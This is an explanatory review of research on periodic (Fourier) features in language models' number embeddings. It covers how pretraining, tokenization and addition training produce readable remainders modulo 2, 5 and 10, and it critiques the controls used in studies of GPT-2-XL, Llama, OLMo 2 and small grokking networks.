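To find out what makes the residue classes separable, they trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared the Transformer, the layered attention architecture of GPT-2 and Llama, with three recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running memory. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent designs, while the LSTM (long short-term memory) dates from 1997. They also compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which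 are rules for adjusting the weights during training. The mod-10 probe gave these results:

| Architecture | κ at T = 10 with Muon | κ at T = 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM, 12 layers | not trained | near chance |

The LSTM is an actual example of what the theorem allows. It had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its Fisher discriminant was about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw token counts, so its embeddings probably held little information about numbers beyond how common they are. The gap is still very large in the fairest comparison, which is with the Transformer trained with AdamW, at 72.1%.

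Recurrence can't be the cause, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent. The number of layers didn't seem to matter either, since an LSTM with 4 layers did no better. But when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, κ rose to 39% at T = 10 and 85% at T = 2. The condition number fell from 8,569 to 1,048, as one would expect if badly distributed scatter had been hiding the remainders.

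The Transformer trained with Muon scored 96.1% at T = 2 and 63.5% at T = 5. Its score at T = 5 was lower than at T = 10, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5. This can happen because a linear classifier can give each class only one convex region. Numbers ending in 3 and 8 have the same remainder modulo 5 but lie on opposite sides of a period-10 circle, so putting them in one class requires a separate period-5 pattern. A model can therefore make the last digit easy to read and still lack a good circle for period 5.

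### Where separable remainders come from

Fu and colleagues then kept the Transformer fixed and removed different kinds of information from its training data:

- In the "swapped" data, every word stays in place, but a run of numbers from other documents replaces the numbers in the text. The numbers still follow one another naturally, but have nothing to do with the words around them.
- In the "isolated" data, the model reads the original text in segments that contain at most a fixed number of number tokens, and it can't use information from other segments.
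- In the "window" data, the model sees only a few consecutive tokens at a time.
- In the "random" data, an independent draw replaces each number. Common numbers remain common, but no number has any connection with its context.

| Training data | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| Isolated, up to eight numbers per segment | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Isolated, up to two numbers per segment | 53.0% |
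| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Isolated, one number per segment | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Swapped | 28.8% |
| Random | chance |

The Fourier spectrum hardly changed in any of these runs. The clearest case is the random data, which preserve only how often each number appears. Training on them still produced the full spikes in the spectrum, but no separable classes.

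The model learns usable remainders from context, and more than one kind of context contributes. When each segment contains only one number, the model never sees two numbers together, but the surrounding words bring κ to 45.0%. When the numbers are swapped, the surrounding words don't help, and the sequence of numbers brings κ to 28.8%. With only one neighbouring token as context, κ is higher than that, at 40.6%.

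Segments with one number are also shorter than the original text, so the drop from 85.4% to 45.0% partly reflects lost words, and the comparison doesn't cleanly separate their contribution from that of other numbers. A test that kept segment length fixed and varied only how many numbers each segment contains would separate the two better.

These experiments show that context matters, but not how it turns into waves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation for a simpler kind of model, word embeddings such as word2vec. These learn from a table M that records, for each pair of words, how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. For the months, the entry depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. If the entry for months m and n is C(m −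 n), then multiplying the table by a wave gives

Σ C(m − n) · exp(2πiνn) = Ĉ(ν) · exp(2πiνm), summing over all n

where Ĉ(ν) is the Fourier transform of C. The wave comes back unchanged except for the factor Ĉ(ν), which makes it an eigenvector of the table. Word-embedding models learn the eigenvectors with the largest factors. Each month therefore gets a cosine and a sine at each of the strongest frequencies, with an amplitude proportional to the square root of Ĉ(ν), and the slowest pair places the twelve months on a circle.

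The formula suggests that number embeddings will have a peak at period 10 only if co-occurrence rises again at distances of 10, 20 and 30, as it would if writers often mentioned round numbers together. If two numbers just occurred together less often the further apart they were, Ĉ(ν) would fall smoothly as the frequency ν rose, and the embeddings would have strong slow waves and weak fast ones, with no peak at period 10.

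Karkada and colleagues also removed from their training text every sentence that mentioned two months, and the months still formed a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that each carry some information about the time of year because their use varies with the season. Something similar may explain why last digits remained partly readable when the Transformer never saw two numbers together.

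Models can learn separable remainders from pretraining on text or from training on some kinds of addition. Showing that GPT-2-XL inherited them from pretraining therefore requires checking whether it had them before Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it.

### GPT-2-XL before fine-tuning

It did. Fu and colleagues ran their probes on the embeddings of eight released models, using the numbers below 1,000 that have a single token in each. Six of the eight scored as follows, with κ in percent:

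| Model | Parameters | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 3 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
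| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

GPT-2-XL's embeddings had almost perfectly separable classes for periods 2, 5 and 10 before any fine-tuning on addition. This fills the main gap in the 2024 argument for that model. Zhou and colleagues were right about GPT-2-XL, although the spikes didn't justify their conclusion.

The probe's flexibility is unlikely to explain its high scores. GPT-2-XL's vectors have 1,600 entries and the probe covers only 819 numbers, so a linear classifier could fit almost any labelling of the numbers it trains on. But the scores are measured on numbers left out of training, and the same kind of probe fails completely for remainders modulo 3 and 7, where flexibility should have helped just as much.

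GPT-2-XL could use these features in its output as well as its input. Its token embeddings double as the unembedding U, so a layer can write to the same direction that a probe uses to recognise numbers ending in 8. Doing so would tend to raise the logits of all numbers ending in 8. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in the MLP of layer 45 after fine-tuning. The layer would have had to learn when to write in that direction, but the direction existed before fine-tuning.

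The scores for T = 3 show that remainders modulo 3 are almost perfectly readable in Llama-3-8B and Mamba-2.8B after pretraining alone. If a study found a period-3 feature in a fine-tuned Llama, it couldn't count the feature as new without checking the original model.

Probes can also recover remainders when a number takes several tokens. Fu and colleagues probed the middle layer at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. Their probes scored 100.0% at T = 10 and 99.0% at T = 1,000 on GPT-2-XL, and 99.1% and 92.1% on Llama-3-8B. The T = 1,000 results are stronger evidence that models combine information from several tokens. The remainder at T = 10 is just the last digit, which the last token always includes, but the remainder at T = 1,000 depends on the last three digits, and the last token may contain only one or two of them.

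### Readable features that a model does not use

Separable remainders still don't show that a model adds with them. In the original GPT-2-XL, a probe could read the last digit from nearly every number, yet the model could hardly add without solved examples, so readable inputs alone were not enough for reliable addition.

A probe can even succeed by reading a different direction from the one the model uses. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, showed this in a very small attention model trained to report the largest number so far in a sequence, which requires it to compare numbers and then identify the largest. The model represents each number from 1 to 1,000 as a vector with 128 entries, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

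A linear probe recovered the numbers' values accurately (R² of 0.981), but the direction it used had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the main direction of variation, along which the numbers lie almost in order. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0.) To find out what this ordered direction did, Hindupur and colleagues replaced only the component along it in one number's vector with the component from a larger number. In 40% of the relevant positions, the model then kept choosing the original number after a bigger one had appeared, but it almost never named the wrong number. When they instead replaced everything except that component, the model named the larger number 92% of the time, but its comparisons hardly changed.

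The model is far simpler than GPT-2-XL, and its task is not addition, but it shows why a high κ doesn't establish that a model uses the periodic pattern. A mod-10 probe finds a direction that reveals the last digit, but the layers that add may respond to a different one. The filtering experiments provide some evidence that the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL does use the pattern, because removing the fast waves produced the kind of errors one would expect from losing the last digit. There is no comparable evidence for GPT-2-XL before fine-tuning.

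### The exception of OLMo 2 32B

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found a model that adds well but apparently lacks sinusoidal embeddings, which suggests that good arithmetic doesn't depend on them. They examined open models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have a single token for every number from 0 to 999.

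Their probe is designed to identify the exact number, which is harder than finding its remainder. It reduces an embedding to 100 dimensions and compares the result with a template for each of the thousand numbers. The templates are learned combinations of fixed sine and cosine waves, so the probe can recognise numbers it wasn't trained on if the embeddings follow a regular wave pattern. In most of the models, it identified nearly all of these numbers.

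The regularity of the pattern seems to matter for arithmetic in these models. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings to fit the probe and left the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This is direct but small-scale evidence that the rest of the model works better with regular embeddings. A control that moved the four embeddings equally far in some other direction would make it more convincing.

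Irregular embeddings may have contributed to the addition errors that Llama 3 1B makes without any adjustment, but there is no sign of the same effect in subtraction. In the addition test, both operands were between 1 and 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could appear as an operand. About 0.4% of the sums should include it, but it appeared in 4.61% of the errors. In the subtraction test, where 977 and 999 could also appear, about 0.6% of the problems should include a misread operand, and 0.39% of the errors did.

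OLMo 2 32B doesn't fit the general pattern. Its number embeddings show little regularity, their spectrum has much more power spread over the normally weak frequencies, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on them. Yet without being given solved examples, the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Of the eight models in the arithmetic test, only Phi 4 made fewer addition errors. Because of OLMo 2's results, Kadlčík and colleagues question how far findings such as those of Zhou and colleagues generalise.

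OLMo 2 32B, the exception, is good evidence that a model can add accurately without a regular sinusoidal pattern in its embedding table, but much weaker evidence that it adds without periodic features. Kadlčík and colleagues did not run mod-T probes on it, and a probe could fail to pick the exact number out of a thousand even if the last digit were easy to read. The first layers could also build periodic features from irregular embeddings, much as GPT-J's first layer helps form its helix.

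*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, doesn't settle the question. It describes sinusoidal representations as "almost perfectly universal". The researchers compared the input embeddings of eight models from the same three families and found that all eight shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. In six models, they also probed every layer on numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical codes. Sinusoidal probes usually identified more than 90% of the numbers, and most of the weaker results were in the first and last layers.

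These results extend the evidence for periodic features beyond the embedding table and arithmetic prompts. But Štefánik and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, do not mention OLMo 2 32B, so they neither retested nor withdrew the exception. Mod-T probes on the model's embeddings and middle layers would show whether it lacks separable remainders or whether they only become separable in a later layer than in other models.

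## Do models trained from scratch on addition lack these features?

GPT-2-XL already had usable features for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 before it was fine-tuned on addition. Training on addition alone might produce the same features, so crediting them to pretraining requires a comparison with a model trained from scratch. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 and concluded that pretraining is crucial. Later experiments by much the same group show that whether a model trained from scratch learns these features depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers.

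### GPT-2-XL from random weights

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL random weights and trained it on the same 27,400 addition problems they had used for fine-tuning. The training settings differed:

| | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Pretrained | Random |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Passes through the training set | 50 | 500 |
| Test accuracy | 99.74% | 94.44% |
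| Errors on 3,420 test problems | About 9 | About 190 |

The model trained from scratch had no high-frequency peaks in its number embeddings or in the logits from its last 15 layers. A single MLP, in layer 40, determined its answers, which were all within 2 of the correct sum. For 15 + 93, it might answer 107 or 110. The fine-tuned model made similar near misses when filters removed the high-frequency components from its attention layers. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model trained from scratch estimates the size of the sum without computing remainders.

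The two spectra are not independent evidence, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output. A spectrum without peaks can also contain high-frequency components. If a layer raised only the logit of 108, the Fourier transform would be equally strong at every frequency. The model picked the exact answer over its neighbours 94% of the time, so it probably had some high-frequency components. The missing peaks show only that these were not concentrated at periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

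The comparison varies more than pretraining, because the model trained from scratch also had a higher learning rate and longer training. Those are reasonable choices for random weights, which have to change more. The dataset is also tiny for this model, which has about 55,000 parameters per training problem and was trained on each problem 500 times, so memorising is easy. But dataset size can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller GPT-2 learned to add perfectly from the same number of problems once it had pretrained embeddings.

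Models trained from scratch can also be highly accurate. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 transformers with two or three layers, trained from random weights on sums and differences of 5- to 15-digit numbers. Many exceeded 99.999% accuracy. The models saw new problems at every training step, so they could not succeed by memorising. GPT-2-XL's lower score may therefore be due as much to its training data as to its lack of pretraining.

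### Long sums and short sums

Fu and colleagues trained Transformers with about 300 million parameters from random weights, each on 3 billion tokens of addition examples in the form a + b = c, without any words. They used two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, with two random seeds for each. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights.

In one version of the task, the operands had one to nine digits, so the longer ones took several tokens. With both optimizers, models that had never seen ordinary text learned smoothly to near-perfect accuracy on new problems. They also showed sharp peaks at the expected periods, and the mod-2, mod-5 and mod-10 probes scored close to 100%.

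The other version used every pair of numbers whose sum is at most 999, about 500,000 pairs. All the operands and sums were single tokens, and training ran for 3 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 passes through the data. The spectra varied with the optimizer and the seed. Muon produced peaks at frequencies that don't match periods of 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, only one of the two runs learned to solve new problems. The probes were near chance for every modulus tested.

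Fu and colleagues also trained a circular probe, which projects each embedding onto a circle and reads the last digit from its angle. On held-out numbers, the probe reached 84% accuracy with embeddings from the nine-digit task and 11%, close to chance, with embeddings from the single-token task.

So training on addition can produce these features without pretraining, if the sums are long enough to need several tokens.

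### Why a long sum wraps round

Llama 3's tokenizer, which Fu and colleagues used, splits 123,456 into 123 and 456. Number these groups from the right, starting at zero, and call the groups of the two operands aᵢ and bᵢ. Each output token is then

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where γᵢ is the carry from the group to the right. The carry is 1 if that group's total reached 1,000 and 0 otherwise, and the rightmost group receives no carry. For 123,456 + 789,544 = 913,000:

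| Group | First number | Second number | Carry in | Ordinary total | Output token | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 456 | 544 | 0 | 1,000 | 000 | 1 |
| Left | 123 | 789 | 1 | 913 | 913 | 0 |

The right group adds 456 and 544 to get 1000, so its output is 000, whereas a total of 999 would have given 999. Consecutive totals can therefore need tokens from opposite ends of the range, which is awkward for a model that arranges numbers along a line. A circle of period 1000 avoids this problem. The angles of 456 and 544 are 164.16° and 195.84°, which add up to a full turn, the same position as 0.

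Shorter periods also work after the wrap if they divide 1,000, because subtracting 1,000 then removes a whole number of turns. In 456 + 544, for example, the last digits add up to 10, and the output, 000, ends in 0. Period 3 does not divide 1,000, so its remainders can be wrong after a wrap. 456 and 544 leave remainders of 0 and 1 when divided by 3, which add up to 1, but 000 leaves 0. A model that used remainders modulo 3 would have to correct them after every wrap.

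A long sum requires an estimate of size as well as remainders. The model writes 913 before 000, so it must first detect the carry from 456 + 544, or it will write 912. The estimate has to be precise here because 456 and 544 add up to exactly 1,000.

Fu and colleagues' equation assumes that the tokenizer groups digits from the right, but Llama 3's tokenizer groups them from the left, so 1,234 becomes 123 and 4. When two four-digit numbers have a four-digit sum, the last output token is a single digit, which the model has to compute modulo 10 instead of 1000. This favours the same periods even more directly.

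The largest single-token sum in the training data is 999, so sums never wrap around. As Fu and colleagues point out, the training examples would be identical if the task were addition modulo 1000 or modulo 1111. Angles add correctly on a circle of any period, whole or fractional, so a circle of period 7.3 would work as well as one of period 10. A model could also represent the numbers along a straight line.

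Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, showed why a line suits ordinary addition. Their toy network adds the embedding vectors of two numbers and passes the result to a small decoder. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 must both give 14, the simplest arrangement makes the two vector sums equal:

E(6) + E(8) = E(5) + E(9)

Enough equations of this kind force the numbers onto a line with equal steps, E(k) = E(0) + k · s. The network can then solve 5 + 9 without having seen it, as long as it has seen 6 + 8. In the experiments with the numbers 0 to 9, this usually happened once the training set contained more than about 40% of the pairs.

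If the sums wrap around after p numbers, taking p equal steps must lead back to the start, so p · s = 0. The step s is then zero and all the numbers share one point, so equal steps along a line cannot represent modular addition. In Liu and colleagues' networks for modular addition, the numbers formed a circle instead.

### Which periods the task selects

The wrapping explains which waves suit long sums but not why training settles on periods 2, 5 and 10. All 500 frequencies that complete a whole number of cycles in 1,000 steps are suitable. Fu and colleagues argue that because their models use one matrix for input and output, the task raises Φ(1000), the power at all harmonics of period 1,000. They infer that this also raises Φ(T) for every T that divides 1,000.

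This last step is weak. With 1,000 numbers, each number is the only member of its class modulo 1000. Φ(1000) is therefore the total power of the embeddings, excluding the constant part, and it can be high even if very little of that power is at period 10. A more likely reason is that remainders modulo small numbers are easier to learn. Parity has only two classes, and together with the remainder modulo 5 it determines the last digit.

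Experiments with other number bases support this explanation. The carry rule has the same form in any base, as *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) derives formally. Fu and colleagues trained models on sums of numbers with up to six digits in three bases:

| Base | Factors with nothing in common | Remainders that the probes could read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 5 | Modulo 2, 5 and 10 |
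| 15 | 3 and 5 | Modulo 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None | None, with peaks at arbitrary frequencies |

The periods depend on the notation. Fu and colleagues attribute the base 16 result to the Chinese remainder theorem, since 16 isn't the product of two smaller coprime numbers. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In base 16, the parity of a sum still depends only on the parities of the two numbers, so a period-2 feature would halve the number of possible last digits. It remains unclear why the model doesn't learn even this feature.

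Ordinary text also uses base 10, so pretraining and training on long sums both favour periods 2, 5 and 10. Finding these periods in a model therefore can't show which one produced them.

The most direct evidence that tokenization matters comes from another experiment, which changed the tokenizer but kept the task, six-digit addition, the same. The model developed the usual peaks and readable remainders when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but neither when most numbers were single tokens. However, the second tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so the model sees each one far less often, and that alone could have kept it from learning good embeddings. Single-token addition modulo 1000 would be a cleaner test, because sums would wrap around at 1000 without requiring more tokens.

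### Digits that wrap in smaller networks

Period-5 patterns also appear in small networks that use one token per digit, where each output digit is a sum modulo 10 plus a carry. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer models on sums below 1,000 from six random initialisations, and all reached perfect accuracy. Inside them, Kruthoff found the inputs arranged in a pentagon, as one would expect from a circle of period 5.

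Kruthoff's models also separate the two parts of the carry equation. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer determines where a carry is needed, and the last MLP adds it. Without that MLP, when a sum had a carry only into the hundreds column, the hundreds digit was right 14% of the time and one too low the other 86%.

However, training on a task that involves modular arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a model will learn these features. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two small models with the same architecture on multiplying two four-digit numbers. The model trained on worked solutions, with steps gradually removed from the data, reached 100% accuracy, while the one trained only on questions and answers solved less than 1%.

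In the successful model, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. A digit's parity determines which pentagon it is on, and its remainder modulo 5 determines which corner. In the failed model, the digits form no obvious pattern, although its output digits are also remainders modulo 10. That model learned the first few digits and the last one but never the four in between, which combine many partial products. Bai and colleagues attribute this to training getting stuck before the model learns to connect distant digits. Even if periodic features help with the task, training may not find a method that uses them.

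### A model that added without readable remainders

In one of Fu and colleagues' single-token runs, with AdamW and seed 42, the model first memorised its training problems. After 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, or at least 500 passes through the data, its accuracy on new problems jumped, a late improvement known as grokking. Although this model had learned to add, linear probes on the single-token models' number embeddings stayed near chance for all moduli, so they could not recover parity or the last digit.

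Fu and colleagues use this run to show how much the outcome depends on the seed. The run also shows, though they do not say so, that single-token addition does not require separable remainders in the embeddings. GPT-2-XL's 94.44% from scratch also suggests this, as does OLMo 2 32B's accurate addition with irregular embeddings. For single-token sums, the features seem to be a helpful starting point rather than a requirement.

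The run also makes it less likely that GPT-2-XL lacked these features only because its training stopped too early, after 500 passes. The smaller model trained for longer and learned the task, but it still had no readable remainders.

But the model may still have used periodic features to add. The probes covered only the embedding table, so later layers may have computed remainders, much as GPT-J's first layer improves its helix. The model could also have used waves whose periods are not whole numbers. A mod-10 probe would miss those, and networks trained on modular addition can depend on them completely.

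### Networks that learn their own frequencies

In modular addition, sums wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer from random weights to add numbers modulo 113. Each number was a single token, and the training set contained 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs. With all five seeds, the network soon memorised these pairs and learned to solve the rest after about 10,000 passes.

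Its number embeddings had only six non-negligible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. Those five were k/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which give periods of about 8.07, 3.23, 2.76, 2.69 and 2.17. For each frequency, with w = 2πk/113, the network adds the angles wa and wb, as in the Clock algorithm proposed for GPT-J. The output weights then give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)).

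For example, 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113. At k = 14, each step around the circle is about 44.6°, so 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. These angles add up to 38.2° after subtracting a full turn, which is also the angle of 17. Other numbers have angles close to this one, but 17 has the highest score after the model adds the five waves.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the network depends on these waves. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. This is stronger causal evidence than we have for most language models, because the ablations tested particular frequencies instead of whole bands.

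Because 113 is prime, none of the five periods is a whole number. Probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 or 10 would very probably fail on this network, even though it needs its Fourier features to add. The same could be true of the single-token model that learned to add. To find out, one would have to remove the strongest frequencies in its embeddings, whatever they are, and check whether it still gets new sums right.

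*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how random weights turn into cosine waves. It studies two-layer networks with 512 neurons trained to add modulo 23. After training, each neuron has a single frequency, ω. Its input weight for the number x follows cos(ωx + φ), and its output weight for the answer j follows cos(ωj + ψ), where φ and ψ are phases.

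If the neuron squares the sum of its two inputs, the result contains cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output weight gives a term proportional to

cos(ω(x + y − j) + 2φ − ψ)

This peaks at the correct answer when ψ = 2φ, and He and colleagues found that training brings the phases into exactly this relation.

Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues prove that, with squared activations and small initial weights, these frequencies grow in parallel and compete. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and its phases are closer to ψ = 2φ. Once one is ahead, it grows much faster than the rest and comes to dominate the neuron. They compare this to a lottery in which the initial weights are the tickets. In a network with 512 neurons, each of the 11 possible frequencies dominates at least one neuron.

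For a prime modulus, the task favors no frequency over another, so the frequency each neuron learns is a matter of chance. A similar effect may explain the peaks at odd frequencies in single-token addition, but He and colleagues assume in their proof that the sums wrap round. In long decimal sums, models trained with either optimizer learned the same periods, which suggests that the number system influences the periods more than the initial weights do.

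### What is left of the 2024 claim

Models trained from scratch can learn Fourier features, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' general conclusion. They learn periods 2, 5 and 10 from long decimal sums, and other periods from modular addition. The conclusion still holds for ordinary single-token sums, where neither GPT-2-XL trained from scratch nor any of the four smaller runs developed the periods that pretrained models have. The evidence is limited to these five runs, and nobody ran remainder probes on the GPT-2-XL trained from scratch, but there is good reason to expect the result because nothing in the task favours those periods.

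The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL almost certainly inherited its Fourier features from pretraining, because it had them before fine-tuning and then trained only on single-token sums. The same inference would be unsafe for a model fine-tuned on nine-digit sums, since training on those sums could have produced features with the same periods even without pretraining. Only a measurement before fine-tuning could show what that model had inherited.

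## How much of the benefit of pretraining lies in the number embeddings?

In a 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition, starting from both its pretrained number embeddings and its 48 pretrained layers. Either could explain why it learned to add better than the same model trained from scratch. They tried to separate the two by giving a new model the pretrained embeddings without the pretrained layers.

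### Pretrained embeddings in an untrained model

The transplant experiment trained two versions of GPT-2-small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) on the same 27,400 addition problems as before. One version started with all its weights random. The other started with pretrained token embeddings, which stayed frozen, and random weights in all other layers. Both versions made 700 passes through the data with the same batch size and learning rate.

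The model with random embeddings solved 53.95% of the test problems, while the one with pretrained embeddings solved all of them and learned much faster. Across five random seeds, models with pretrained embeddings always reached 100% accuracy, while those without them stayed below 60%.

The number embeddings have a large effect for such a small part of the model. GPT-2-small's vectors have 768 entries, so the embeddings for the numbers from 0 to 520 contain about 400,000 values, or 0.3% of the parameters. With pretrained embeddings, a small model whose other layers started untrained did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which reached 99.74%. Pretrained layers are evidently not necessary for accurate addition on this task. They may still shorten training, since GPT-2-XL needed only 50 passes through the data, but the models differ too much in size for a fair comparison.

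The embeddings matter so much here because random ones carry no information about how the 521 numbers are related, so the model has to learn their order from the sums alone. Each number up to 260 is an operand in about 210 of the training problems. Larger numbers occur only as answers, and 400, for instance, is the answer to about 49 problems.

The size of the gap is less certain. GPT-2-XL reached 94.44% when trained from scratch on the same problems with twice the initial learning rate, so the small model's 53.95% may be a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues don't describe a search for the small model's best learning rate. They also didn't try the transplant on GPT-2-XL, where there were only about five percentage points to gain.

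### What the transplant leaves open

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the Fourier features in the embeddings. This is plausible, because a linear probe can read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from GPT-2's pretrained embeddings. But when Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-2's number embeddings into ten clusters, the numbers grouped by size as well as by whether they were multiples of 10. Information about size is useful too, because a model that starts out with similar embeddings for 15 and 16 can generalise from one to the other without using remainders.

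The transplant also included the embeddings of the words in the questions. It may have included the output weights too, since GPT-2 normally uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output, but the 2024 preprint doesn't specify whether the transplanted model did. If it did, the model also received a pretrained output direction for 400 and every other answer.

Several controls could isolate the periodic part. The most direct would be to filter it out of the embeddings before the transplant. For the numbers from 0 to 519, removing every harmonic of period 10 comes down to a simple subtraction:

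e′(n) = e(n) − (μ_r − μ)

Here r is the last digit of n, μ_r is the average vector of all numbers ending in r, and μ is the average of all the vectors. The filter moves the ten class averages to the same point, which removes the power at periods 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. It shifts 8, 108 and 118 by the same amount, so the differences between them, which reflect size, stay the same. If a model with these embeddings still reached 100%, the periodic features would not be what made the transplant work. If it fell back to about 54%, they almost certainly would be. (A thorough version would also remove nearby frequencies, because a wave that grows or shrinks along the number line spreads some of its power to them.)

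Shuffling the embeddings could also test this by removing one kind of information at a time. Exchanging vectors only among numbers with the same last digit would preserve the remainders but destroy the information about size. Exchanging them only within each group of ten, such as 100 to 109, would roughly preserve size but scramble the last digits. A model with frozen random embeddings would test whether freezing itself helps, since the 2024 comparison changed both the source of the embeddings and whether they were trainable.

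There appear to be no published results for any of these controls. Two related experiments support the general idea that embeddings can account for much of what a model has to learn, but neither isolates periodicity. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reverses the transplant by leaving the inner layers at their random initial values and training only the embeddings and the unembedding. These models reached perfect accuracy on four tasks, including decimal addition and modular addition, and their embeddings for modular addition formed circles. However, training could fit those embeddings to the random layers above them, whereas GPT-2's embeddings were pretrained with different layers from the ones they were transplanted into.

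*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) reports that models learned to add three or four numbers faster when they reused the embedding layer of a model that had learned to add two. In one of these settings, the number of training steps before the model generalised fell from about 42,000 to about 10,000, although individual runs varied widely. The reused embeddings were learned from sums instead of text, so useful number embeddings don't have to come from language.

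### Two checkpoints with similar spikes

The closest experiment to a filtered transplant is a fine-tuning comparison by Fu and colleagues. It used two of their Transformers, each with about 300 million parameters. One was pretrained on ordinary text and the other on the "random" data, in which every number is replaced by an independent draw. Both had Fourier spikes at the usual periods, but only the model pretrained on ordinary text had separable residue classes.

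Fu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on six-digit and nine-digit addition and tested them on 5,000 sums during training. The model with separable classes learned much faster on both tasks. Since both models had spikes, this is good evidence that spikes alone don't provide the benefit. Fu and colleagues conclude that better separability "could imply better downstream performance".

The caution is justified, because they compared whole models, and these differ in more than their remainders:

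- The inner layers had different training. In ordinary text, a number often depends on earlier numbers, as when a total follows its parts or a date range ends after it begins. A model can learn to copy and compare numbers from such text. In the random data, earlier numbers are useless for predicting the next one, so the model had every reason to ignore them.
- The random data also hide the order of the numbers. All that distinguishes 107 from 108 in these data is how often each occurs. Small numbers are more common, so frequency gives a rough indication of size, but no more than that. The second model therefore probably lacked a good representation of size as well as of remainders.

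The result is thus stronger evidence that pretraining on meaningful numbers matters than that periodic features do. Training on long sums can also produce separable remainders even in a model trained from scratch, so the second model may have developed them during fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues plot the learning curves but don't report whether it did.

A better test could mostly use models they already have. Their other models, trained on swapped numbers, short windows or isolated numbers, have mod-10 probe scores between those of these two. Fine-tuning all of them would show whether learning speed rises steadily with separability. Moving only the number embeddings from each model into the same untrained network would also prevent differences in the inner layers from affecting the comparison.

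### Fourier features built by hand

Another approach is to skip pretraining and write the features into the embeddings directly. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, did this with a method called Fourier Number Embedding. It replaces each number in the text with a single number token and adds a vector computed from the number's value. The vector contains a cosine and a sine for each digit, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For 108, the calculation is:

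| Period T | 108 mod T | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 8 | 28.8° | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 108 | 38.88° | 0.78 | 0.63 |

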